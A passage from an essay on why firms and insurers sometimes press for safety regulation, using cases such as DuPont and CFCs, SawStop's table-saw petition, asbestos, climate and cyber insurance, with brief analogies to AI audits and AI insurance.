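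In March 2003 the USDA tightened its conditions for trials of drug-producing crops. It doubled the minimum distance between drug-producing corn and other corn to one mile, required separate machinery for planting and harvesting, and planned seven inspections of each site. It still allowed companies to use food crops.

The food companies probably helped make these conditions stricter, but they had not put the subject on the agenda. The White House had proposed tighter controls on crop trials in August 2002, before the public knew about the contamination, and environmental groups were also campaigning. Food companies faced opposition from farm states that hoped to profit from the new crops. In October 2002 the biotechnology industry's association promised to keep drug-producing corn out of the main corn-growing region, but it dropped the policy in December after Midwestern politicians objected.

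### Why Anheuser-Busch did not need a law

The brewer Anheuser-Busch got a quicker result in 2005 by using its buying power. Ventria Bioscience, a Californian company, planned to grow rice in southeast Missouri that contained two human proteins, mainly for treating diarrhoea. Anheuser-Busch, which brewed with rice and bought more of it than any other American company, announced in April that it would buy no Missouri rice if the project went ahead. Within days, the companies agreed that Anheuser-Busch would drop its threat and Ventria would keep its rice at least 120 miles from Missouri's commercial rice fields.

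Missouri was one of the smaller rice-growing states, so the brewer could buy elsewhere fairly easily, but the state's farmers could not easily replace their largest customer. Many of them already opposed the project because they feared losing exports, and their opposition alone might have stopped it. Still, the speed of the agreement suggests that the brewer's threat mattered.

No public rule resulted. The agreement protected Missouri's rice but left Ventria free to grow its crop in other states, which it did. A food company that depended on the national corn supply could not have protected itself so easily.

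The fear of losing markets soon proved reasonable. In August 2006, traces of an unapproved rice made by Bayer turned up in American supplies. The rice resisted a weedkiller and produced no drug. Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, and Bayer later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

### When buyers defend the hazard

A buyer often gains more from a cheap input than it loses from the danger. Suppose a food company buys 100,000 tonnes of a crop a year, and a safety rule would add $20 a tonne to the price, costing the company $2 million a year. If the rule would prevent $5 million of harm a year, but only $500,000 of that falls on the company, the company should oppose it. If the rule would also remove a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $60 million recall, saving the company an average of $3 million a year, the company should support it, even if the harm to everyone else is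 the same.

A company that buys a hazardous product is more willing to support rules if it can pass on the higher price they cause, which is easier when its competitors have to pay it too. It is also more willing if a good substitute is available, as one eventually was for manufacturers that used CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Businesses that use AI may face a similar choice between a cheaper product and a safer one.

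GM had the opposite incentive in the 1920s. Lead let it build more powerful engines, and mostly poisoned workers in the plants that made the additive. When public health scientists challenged leaded petrol in 1925, the car and oil industries pressed the Public Health Service to end its hearings early, before experts could discuss safer additives. GM also owned part of Ethyl at the time, so it was defending its profits from lead as well as its engines.

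The Chicago packers wanted federal inspectors to certify their exports, but they lost money whenever an inspector condemned a diseased animal. According to Newman, they secretly sold some of the condemned meat to Americans until Congress set penalties for this in 1895.

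## What happens when supporters sell the remedy?

In 1980, manufacturers that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) joined CFC producers in opposing new limits on the chemicals. Six years later DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, endorsed an international limit. By then it could hope to sell replacements for CFCs.

A company may sell a substitute for a hazardous product, a device that makes the product safer or a rival technology. It profits when a rule makes people buy this remedy, whether or not the remedy prevents any harm.

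### How DuPont came to accept limits

CFCs do not burn and are not toxic, which made them popular in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, so more people would get skin cancer. DuPont called the theory speculative but promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health.

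American shoppers acted before the evidence was in. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs as propellants in most of them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain that American producers then had too many factories and could not raise their prices. Smith (1998) puts DuPont's after-tax profit on CFCs in the early 1980s at 3 per cent of sales. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

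When the EPA proposed in 1980 to limit other uses of CFCs too, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which united producers and users. The users had little reason to want limits, because every known alternative cost more. The proposal soon stalled. New studies predicted less ozone loss, the public had lost interest and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

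In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following summer, two DuPont scientists modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In a September 1986 statement, DuPont supported a worldwide limit on emissions, though it still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It added that substitutes could be on sale in volume within about five years if the market or regulators provided an incentive.

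The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. In February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise, and in early March its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the United States and Europe. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, but gave no date (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, Los Angeles Times).

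### Profit, science or the law?

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make the substitutes. Customers would not pay that much unless a rule removed CFCs from the market. Most could afford the higher price, however, because a refrigerator that contained $1 of CFCs would need only $5 to $10 of the substitute.

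Suppose a company sells $600 million of CFCs a year, about as much as DuPont did, and makes a 3 per cent profit, or $18 million. A ban then cuts the volume it sells by two-thirds, but the substitute sells for six times the price, so its sales double to $1.2 billion. At a profit margin of 10 per cent, a figure assumed for illustration, it earns $120 million. Even if its investors want $50 million of that as a return on new factories, the remaining $70 million is almost four times its earlier profit.

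Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, disputes that substitutes were ready. In a reply in Grist (2011), he writes that DuPont learned nothing new about them between 1979 and 1986, and that the important advances came after governments had agreed to halve CFCs. American producers had accepted something like a freeze, and protested loudly when negotiators went further. Parson traces the rumour of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. His description fits an article that Maxwell co-wrote. The 1997 paper is more careful and credits DuPont with only limited progress.

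Patent data support Parson on this point. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes with patents on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The numbers were flat before 1987. Her main estimate is that the treaty then raised the number of patents mentioning substitutes by about 400 per cent, though a more cautious method gives about 135 per cent. The increase was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would probably have filed a burst of patents straight after the treaty.

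Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont patented a way of making HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, as early as 1980. But turning a patented process into a product that is cheap, safe and suitable for existing machines takes much more work. Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that in 1988 the industry forecast that commercial production would not begin before 1993.

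American law gave DuPont another reason to change sides. The EPA had formally found in 1980 that CFCs endangered the public, which obliged it to act. When it did not, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued, as it had over lead in petrol. In NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, lawyer David Doniger recalls that a settlement gave the agency until 1986 to decide on domestic limits. Under such limits, American producers might have lost more of their market while foreign rivals carried on, as had happened with aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe agree that DuPont's environmental manager thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

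The science and the legal threat explain the timing better than profit. Substitutes would already have sold for more than CFCs in 1980, when DuPont was organising the opposition. If DuPont had been counting on a profitable new market in 1986, it would probably have spent heavily on research and asked for rapid cuts. Smith finds that until 1988 it spent less than half its usual share of sales on developing substitutes, and it wanted a transition lasting 20 to 30 years. Profit probably made DuPont less determined to resist, and it became a stronger motive once the company had invested in the new chemicals. In 1991 DuPont urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

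DuPont's change of mind helped the treaty by breaking up the industry's united opposition, but governments decided how deep the cuts would be. The US Senate voted 80 to 2 in 1987 for strong action. Sunstein gives much of the credit to a study by the president's economic advisers, which found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even by the industry's own estimates.

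### Why DuPont is a borderline case

DuPont made the hazardous product, so it was not strictly a third party, as a company that sold only substitutes would have been. The two would have wanted different rules, because an immediate ban would have helped the substitute seller, while DuPont still had CFC factories with useful life left and customers whose equipment needed CFCs. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, and said this was partly because the American government had asked it to.

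DuPont could afford to switch because CFCs accounted for only about 2 per cent of its sales. A company that made nothing but CFCs would have had much more to lose. DuPont also had an advantage over any outsider, since governments were likely to believe the largest producer when it said substitutes were possible.

However, DuPont's interest in safety did not extend beyond its own products. The company planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone. When environmental groups proposed banning many of these too, a DuPont spokesman told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them. HFCs, another group of substitutes, do not damage the ozone layer but contribute to global warming. DuPont spun off the business as Chemours in 2015. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours sought the EPA's help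 both to promote its next generation of coolants and to hold off more environmentally friendly ones.

### When the remedy does not fit the hazard

Thomas Edison, whose company supplied direct current, called for a ban on his competitors' alternating current. But high-voltage wires of either kind could kill. New York eventually required them to be buried, which protected people in the street without putting anyone out of business. Edison opposed burying them, arguing that it would only move the deaths into "man-holes, houses, stores, and offices".

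The gas companies' remedy, a return to gas lamps, was more dangerous than electric light. The companies' warnings about the "mystic nerve energy" of electric wires helped spread a fear that went well beyond the real dangers, and some New Yorkers refused to have even doorbell wires.

Makers of flame retardants had more success with furniture. From 1975, California required the foam inside furniture to resist a small open flame, and manufacturers usually complied by adding these chemicals. The largest producers later funded a group called Citizens for Fire Safety, which campaigned to keep such rules. The chemicals escaped into household dust and people's bodies, and researchers linked some of them to hormonal and developmental harm. The fire safety benefit was also doubtful, because a sofa's cover usually catches fire before its foam. In 2013 California switched to a test of whether furniture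 smoulders, which manufacturers could pass without the chemicals.

### SawStop and the problem of monopoly

SawStop's remedy for table-saw injuries works much better, but the company held patents on it. According to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, the system detects skin touching the blade, slams an aluminium block into the teeth and drops the blade below the table. In demonstrations, the blade barely nicks a hot dog. The sudden stop also tends to ruin the blade, and replacing the parts takes about 15 minutes.

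In April 2003, SawStop's founders petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to set a safety standard for all table saws. The commission opened a rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. Under the revised proposal (Federal Register, 2023), a saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe that stood in for a finger and approached the blade at one metre a second. The commission expected the rule to prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. Better blade guards, which a voluntary standard had required on new saws since 2010, had not reduced injuries.

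The proposal did not name SawStop, but competitors had to find a way to comply without infringing SawStop's patents. Bosch released a saw that pulled the blade away from the user's hand, but SawStop won a patent case that kept the Bosch saw out of the American market.

A mandate makes this kind of control more valuable. Suppose an ordinary saw costs $150, and a buyer would pay up to $120 extra for a brake. Without a rule, the patent owner can charge that buyer no more than $120 for the brake, because the ordinary saw is still on sale. If a rule removes ordinary saws from the shops, and the same buyer would pay up to $500 for a saw with a brake rather than go without, the patent owner could charge up to $350 for the brake. Real prices would depend on competition, but buyers of the cheapest saws, which cost as little as $129 in 2023, had good reason to worry about higher prices.

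The problem was shrinking by the time the commission decided. Two of the patents had expired, and in 2024 SawStop offered to give up another important one if the rule took effect. But the commission withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025. According to the Federal Register (2025), it does not intend to issue a final rule and would have to publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The commission has since listed the withdrawal among its achievements, saying it "prevented a would-be table saw monopoly". In ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*, consumer advocates said that more people would suffer amputations.

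The monopoly was a reasonable objection to the rule but a weaker reason to abandon it. If SawStop had licensed its patents to every manufacturer at a modest price, buyers could have had the safer saws without the monopoly.

### A result or a product?

When a seller promotes a rule, it helps to ask whether the rule sets a safety result that anyone may meet or names a product. The American scrubber rule for coal-fired power stations named a product, while the Montreal Protocol limited harmful chemicals and let users decide how to manage without them. Many electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped needing to clean them, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

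| Rule or proposal | What it required | Who could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's proposed ban | No alternating current | Only suppliers of direct current |
| California's 1975 furniture standard | Foam that resisted a small flame | Anyone in principle, but mostly users of flame retardants |
| Table-saw proposal | A cut no deeper than 3.5 mm | Anyone who could avoid or license SawStop's patents |
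| Montreal Protocol | Less production and use of listed chemicals | Anyone who could replace them or do without |

The middle two rows show why a rule's wording is not enough to judge it by. A rule can be open to everyone on paper while patents leave only one practical way to comply. A test can also measure the wrong thing. California's checked how foam reacted to a flame but ignored how the chemicals in it affected people. The same problems could arise if firms that sell AI audits promote a law requiring audits.

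Requiring a specific product is sometimes justified. When Congress required airbags in 1991, it ruled out the detachable belts that the earlier, more open rule had allowed. Several companies made airbags, so Congress did not have to choose a single supplier.

### Is this regulatory capture?

The R Street Institute argues that when an industry and sincere campaigners support the same regulation, the rules raise costs for smaller rivals and customers pay more, just as if the industry had lobbied alone. Some of this happened with CFCs, where Maxwell and Briscoe count small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers because they could not compete in the market for substitutes.

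But a profitable rule can still serve the public. World production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the Montreal Protocol, according to Dugoua, and the ozone layer benefited regardless of DuPont's motives. To establish capture, a critic would have to show that the public did worse under the rule than it would have done under a realistic alternative. That is probably true of California's furniture standard, but it is clearly not true of the Montreal Protocol.

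A seller's motive is still useful evidence, because knowing it helps identify which parts of a rule to check. DuPont, for example, had good reason to exaggerate the need for HCFCs. Congress did not simply take the company's word, and in 1990 it limited HCFCs and taxed the windfall profits companies could make as CFCs became scarce.

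## Why did some who bore the cost not press for rules?

State Farm, General Motors and DuPont each came to support a rule that could save or earn them money. Other organisations lost money to a hazard, or expected to, and never pressed seriously for a rule against it. This was true of insurers with asbestos, climate change and attacks on computer systems.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called *exit*, or stay and try to change it, which he called *voice*. Lobbying for a safety rule is a form of voice. An insurer exits when it refuses a customer, stops selling in a region or adds an *exclusion*, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. Raising premiums is a milder form of exit, because the insurer keeps the customer but passes on the expected loss. Hirschman argued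 that easy exit tends to weaken voice, partly because the people who would complain most effectively are often the first to leave.

Being able to exit also limits how much a party can gain from a rule. Suppose an insurer would earn $5 million a year from a group of factories if they were free of one hazard, but the hazard adds $40 million a year in claims (the figures are invented). If the insurer had to keep covering the factories, a rule that eliminated the hazard would be worth $40 million a year to it. If it can drop them, the rule is worth only the $5 million a year it would otherwise forgo. If it can raise premiums by $40 million a year without losing customers, the rule is worth nothing to it.

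### Asbestos workers and their life insurers

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and its dust scars the lungs and causes cancer. *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades (Inorganic Dusts)* (Hoffman, 1918) recorded that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to insure asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy. Hoffman was the statistician at Prudential, a large life insurer, and the federal government published his study.

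The insurers had very little evidence. Prudential's records for 1907 to 1914 contained only 13 deaths of asbestos workers, three of them from tuberculosis of the lungs. Hoffman also cited a British factory inspector's report on a weaving works with fewer than 40 employees, where five people with lung disease had died in five years. The inspector called for ventilation to draw off the dust, and a doctor began examining the workers every year.

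The evidence on asbestos was enough to justify refusing a policy, because an insurer can turn a customer down on suspicion alone. A government would have wanted much better evidence before imposing costs on an industry. Hoffman asked for a fuller medical investigation of asbestos rather than a rule. He went further on stone cutting, a much larger trade with better records, and headed one passage about it "Urgency of drastic regulations".

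Insurers lost almost nothing by refusing to cover asbestos workers. If a company could have made a profit of $1 a year on each of 2,000 workers, it gave up $2,000 a year by refusing them, hardly enough to hire a lobbyist. Refusing them also limited the insurers' records, since a company learns little about the deaths of people it does not cover.

The life insurer Metropolitan Life later paid for research on dust diseases and for the salaries of some staff at the US Public Health Service. Its involvement could also serve employers. Zinc and lead mining companies that were likely to help fund one project preferred to stay in the background so they could tell their workers the advice came from the insurer and the government.

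The largest insurance losses fell on other companies, the liability insurers that had covered asbestos manufacturers for decades. Their policies often paid for any injury that occurred in the policy year, however late the victim sued. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, and lawsuits multiplied. Insurers had to pay under policies they had sold long before, and by the early 1990s asbestos claims had helped bring Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, close to ruin.

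The life insurers that suspected asbestos was dangerous avoided the risk, while the liability insurers that would pay for the harm sold cover without charging for that risk. The liability insurers could have found out more, because by the mid-1930s researchers had found lung damage in many asbestos textile workers and doctors had reported the first cases suggesting that asbestos caused cancer.

### Why a long delay weakens the incentive

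Asbestos diseases often appear 20 to 40 years after a worker first breathes the dust. Suppose that in 1940 a rule on dust would have spared one liability insurer $100 million in claims 35 years later. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, that saving is worth only $9.4 million in 1940. If the insurer also sees only a one-in-five chance that courts will ever hold its customers liable, the value falls to $1.9 million. If the claims were certain to arrive the following year, avoiding them would be worth about $93 million. The managers paying for the lobbying in 1940 would also have retired before it saved the company anything.

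Delay also weakens an insurer's motive to prevent harm, and this effect is probably more important. When a boiler exploded, its insurer paid at once and could still prevent the next explosion. When asbestos claims arrived in the 1970s, they came from people who had breathed the dust decades earlier, so no new rule could reduce them. By then the insurers had a strong financial motive to dispute claims rather than to control dust. They argued in court about which years' policies covered the claims, and by the mid-1980s they were routinely excluding asbestos from new policies.

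Governments regulated asbestos for other reasons. Britain introduced dust controls for asbestos factories in 1931, after government inspectors had studied the workers. The United States set its first national limit on asbestos in workplaces in 1971, after research on insulation workers and pressure from trade unions. The many claims that followed the Borel decision cannot explain that limit, because the decision came two years later.

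### Why insurers did not become a climate lobby

In the early 1990s insurers looked like natural opponents of fossil fuels. Hurricane Andrew caused record insured losses in 1992 and bankrupted several insurers. Jeremy Leggett, a geologist who worked on climate change for Greenpeace, urged the industry to use its political influence and its investments against coal and oil. Paterson (1999), in *Global Finance and Environmental Politics*, explains why it seemed plausible that insurers would do so. They calculate premiums from past losses, and climate change makes those losses a less reliable guide to future ones. They are also an important part of global finance, so many observers expected governments to listen to them.

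By 2001 the results had disappointed environmentalists. Paterson (2001), in *Risky Business*, attributes part of the disappointment to constraints and opportunities within the insurance business, and much of the rest to environmentalists' simplistic understanding of how much power insurers had.

Insurers have limited interest in pressing for emissions rules, partly because most property policies last only a year. Suppose warming raises an insurer's expected storm claims by 2 per cent a year, from $1 billion to $1.02 billion. The insurer might lose $20 million before it can adjust its premiums, but it can then raise them to cover later increases. A law that cut emissions today would hardly change losses over the next few years. Most of its benefit would come decades later and go to future property owners through lower premiums and less damage.

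Leggett's argument does not depend on gradual increases, however. If losses become so large or unpredictable that insurers cannot price them, higher premiums offer little protection, which gives an insurer good reason to want slower warming. But each insurer can also reduce its own danger within a few years, without anybody else's agreement, by holding more capital, buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or leaving the most exposed places.

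State Farm could escape much of the cost of Californian wildfires by selling fewer policies. In May 2023 it stopped accepting new applications for home insurance in the state, citing building costs, growing exposure to catastrophes and a difficult reinsurance market. When the company went to court for airbags, it could hardly have escaped the cost of car crashes by refusing to insure cars without them, because in 1981 almost no cars had airbags.

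Insurers also make money from fossil fuels. They invest premiums in energy companies, and they insure oil rigs, pipelines and power stations. Suppose an insurer owns $2 billion of shares and bonds in such companies, and a climate law would immediately cut the value of these investments by 10 per cent, or $200 million. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the law would have to save the insurer about $1.5 billion in claims 30 years later to make up for this loss. The insurer could sell the investments first, but then it would have less reason to care whether the law passed.

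Insurers did respond to climate change. *A Global Review of Insurance Industry Responses to Climate Change* identified 643 activities by 244 insurers and related organisations, an average of between two and three each. This count does not measure the effect on emissions, and insurers mostly adapted their own business instead of trying to slow warming. They had a stronger interest in building codes, which can reduce claims from the next storm.

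The most ambitious joint effort was the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which eight large insurers and reinsurers launched with United Nations support in 2021. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to the businesses they insured down to net zero by 2050. This was an attempt at private regulation, and it had the usual weakness that a coal mine could switch to a less demanding insurer. Members therefore needed to act together, which exposed them to accusations of breaking competition law. Munich Re cited this risk when it left in March 2023. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general challenged the members' targets, and many more companies left. The United Nations closed the alliance in April 2024 and replaced it with a forum that does not require members to set targets.

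Competition law helps explain why the alliance collapsed, but not why its members failed to become a powerful lobby for climate laws. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for legislation. A law would also have bound the insurers that stayed outside the alliance. More likely, insurers did not expect to gain enough from such a law to justify a political fight with their customers and the states that regulate them.

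### What cyber insurers could not see

Cyber insurance pays for losses from attacks on computer systems and other digital failures. Delay is much less of a problem with these losses than with asbestos or the climate. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, and the company may call its insurer the same day.

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help this market grow. Officials thought insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, then reward customers for adopting them. They also thought insurers could update their conditions every year, while a new regulation might take several years. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but did little to strengthen security.

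The insurers never had good data on cyberattacks. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputation or avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers did not expect the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

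Cyber insurers were not much better at judging which customers were careful. Most rely on long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Thorough technical checks are expensive, and brokers and customers prefer insurers that ask for less. Many insurers therefore base premiums mainly on a company's revenue and industry, so the company has little financial reason to improve its security. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and still did not develop a system for verifying customers' precautions.

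Evidence from the insurance industry supports much of this. The Geneva Association (2026), an industry body, describes an analysis of American policies sold through a large broker between 2019 and 2022. Specialist firms scan companies' systems from outside and give them security scores, which help predict attacks. These scores made no clear difference to whether a company obtained cover, and had little influence on premiums. Insurers relied more on what companies reported about themselves, and controlled their losses mainly by limiting how much cover they sold. When the policy limit is small, even a generous discount may do little to improve security, since a company will not spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that pays out at most $100,000.

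### Why insurers accepted missing records

Insurers could have learned a lot from the investigations that follow a cyberattack. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about what happens to this information. Lawyers usually run the investigation to keep its findings out of court. They often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report.

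Insurers almost never receive anything in writing. The lawyer normally answers their factual questions by phone, and several insurers complained that the answers were vague or wrong. One broker described lawyers who presented slides but would not let insurers photograph them. According to one interviewee, every carrier badly wants data but does not know what data it needs.

The insurers tolerated the lack of written reports largely because they also pay when victims sue. Suppose a report would add $300,000 to the expected cost of one lawsuit, while its lessons would prevent $500,000 of losses across all insurers' customers. An insurer with a tenth of the market would pay the $300,000 and save only $50,000. Interviewees also thought that an insurer that demanded reports might lose customers to one that did not.

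A law could solve both problems. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigation records from use in lawsuits, while requiring attacked companies to disclose specific technical evidence. Insurers would then get better data without higher legal costs, and customers could not avoid disclosure by switching insurers. This is close to an ideal rule for an interested third party. Yet, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, the industry asked for a government backstop, meaning public money to cover catastrophic losses.

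Insurers wanted a backstop because many policyholders can suffer cyber losses at once. Companies in every industry use Windows and a few large cloud providers, so an insurer cannot spread its risk just by covering different industries. Without a backstop, many insurers excluded attacks by foreign governments or on critical infrastructure, and limited how much cover they sold. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) traces how insurers passed some of the remaining risk to reinsurers and, more recently, to investors who buy bonds tied to cyber catastrophes.

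In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff believe reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not expected insurers to gather the data. British boiler insurers had delayed public rules by lobbying against them, but cyber insurers may have caused a similar delay merely because of this expectation.

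### Did insurers make logins safer?

The best evidence against this gloomy account is insurers' push for multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Coalition, a cyber insurer, would halve a customer's deductible, by up to $10,000, if the customer used MFA for business email and a breach of that email caused the loss. Insurers became stricter after the surge in ransomware. Tech Newsday's *Cyber Insurers Now Demanding Corporations Have MFA* (2021) quotes a specialist at a broker who said that several North American insurers were refusing companies without it.

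A company that needs insurance can pass up a discount for taking a precaution, but it can't ignore an insurer's refusal to cover it without one. When several insurers make the same demand at once, it can't easily avoid the precaution by switching. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers were probably not the only cause, since technology companies were also promoting it and New York already required it of many financial firms.

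How much harm multifactor authentication prevented depends on what one measures. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22 per cent, and by 98.56 per cent even where a password had leaked.

The effect on whole companies is much smaller. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched claims with companies' answers to security questionnaires. Companies that used multi-factor authentication for all remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Groundbreaking research from Marsh McLennan reveals direct link between key cybersecurity controls*.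 That would reduce a 10 per cent annual chance of a successful attack to about 7 per cent, whereas a 99 per cent reduction would leave 0.1 per cent.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, suggests some reasons for the difference. Companies may leave gaps when they introduce multi-factor authentication, and large ones may face more skilful attackers. Even the smaller effect may not be due entirely to multi-factor authentication. In one of the studies, 69 per cent of attacked organisations that used it paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those that didn't. An extra login step doesn't help recover locked data, so the organisations that adopted it were probably better prepared in other ways too.

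The precaution insurers insisted on, multi-factor authentication, had the weakest link with fewer claims of all the measures tested in the broker's data. "Hardening", which means closing off unnecessary features and connections that an attacker could use, had the strongest. Companies that did this were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's view that insurers did not really know which precautions to demand.

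Results for insurers' own customers are encouraging but hard to interpret. In a presentation recorded by the NAIC (2024), the association of American insurance regulators, the insurer Coalition said its policyholders made 64 per cent fewer claims than the market average. Like the boiler insurers, Coalition may have attracted or selected safer customers. *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025* (Lerner, 2026) reports that Marsh attributed the fall among its clients partly to better precautions, including multi-factor authentication. Claims had begun to rise again by late 2025.

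Insurers probably did speed up the spread of a useful precaution, with a modest effect on the number of successful attacks, though Schwarcz and Wolff are right about most of what insurers failed to do. The insurers' conditions also did not reach many of the organisations that most needed help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) notes that many smaller businesses and local governments have no cyber insurance, and that most policies do more to encourage dealing with a breach than preventing one.

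It is less clear that a law requiring multi-factor authentication would have done better. The review of 18 studies found that how well a company uses a precaution matters more than whether it has one. The review therefore argues that compulsory lists of precautions are unlikely to reduce risk much, and that public services that help companies fix known weaknesses quickly would be better. The stronger criticism of the insurers is that they did not press for compulsory reporting, which would have shown them what worked.

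### Can withdrawal push governments to act?

An insurer that leaves a market can cause other people to demand action, even if it never lobbies for anything itself. A homeowner who cannot buy insurance may be unable to get a mortgage, and builders, lenders and local politicians soon notice.

When insurers have withdrawn, governments have often responded, but mainly by restoring cover. After Hurricane Andrew, Florida restricted how quickly insurers could drop customers and set up public bodies to insure homes and share the largest losses. When insurers began excluding terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, Congress agreed within 14 months to pay part of any future losses. When cover became scarce in California, the state let insurers set prices using forward-looking models of fire risk, in return for covering more homes in dangerous areas. None of these measures directly made a storm,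 an attack or a fire less harmful, and public cover that is too cheap can encourage people to build in dangerous places.

When insurers withdraw cover, safety improves more if customers know how to get it back. A company that lost its cyber cover in 2021 could install multi-factor authentication and apply again. In 2022 California ordered insurers to give discounts to homeowners who took listed precautions against wildfire, such as fitting fire-resistant roofs. But discounts are little use to an owner whose insurer has left the area. Riedenstein expects insurers' new exclusions for AI to encourage clearer safety standards, but that will depend on whether insurers say what they would require to restore cover.

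Who loses cover also matters. Californian homeowners are numerous, they vote, and their houses secure loans from large banks. The asbestos workers whom life insurers refused were a small group with little political influence, and no bank or builder had a reason to complain on their behalf.

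## Which conditions separate success from failure?

State Farm and the cyber insurers both paid for damage involving other companies' technology, but only State Farm fought for a safety rule. Seven conditions might explain differences like this. A party has more reason to press for a rule if it bears the loss, can trace the loss to the technology, and sees losses often enough to measure them. It also has more reason if a known remedy costs less than the loss, and if it cannot cheaply leave the market or exclude the risk. The last two conditions are that the party is large or organised enough to overcome free riding, and that it does not gain more from the technology's growth than it loses from the hazard.

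The table marks each condition as it stood when the party had to decide whether to act. "Disputed" covers both thin evidence and open disagreement, and many of the marks are judgement calls.

| Party and rule | Bears the loss | Can trace it | Loss recurs | Cheap remedy | No easy exit | Large or organised | No bigger stake in growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire insurers, wiring codes | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Private rules became law |
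| Car insurers, airbags | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Present | Airbags probably spread sooner |
| General Motors, unleaded petrol | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Rule passed, but GM added little |
| Chicago packers, export inspection | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Packers shaped the law |
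| Food companies, drug-producing crops | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Conditions probably stricter |
| DuPont, CFC limits | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Present | Absent | Industry opposition split |
| SawStop, table saws | Absent | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Present | Regulator withdrew the proposal |
| British boiler insurers, state inspection | Disputed | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Disputed | Insurers opposed and delayed it |
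| Liability insurers, asbestos dust | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Present | Disputed | No push for a rule |
| Property insurers, carbon emissions | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Present | Absent | Little push for a rule |
| Cyber insurers, attack reporting | Present | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Insurers sought public money instead |

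### Which conditions look necessary?

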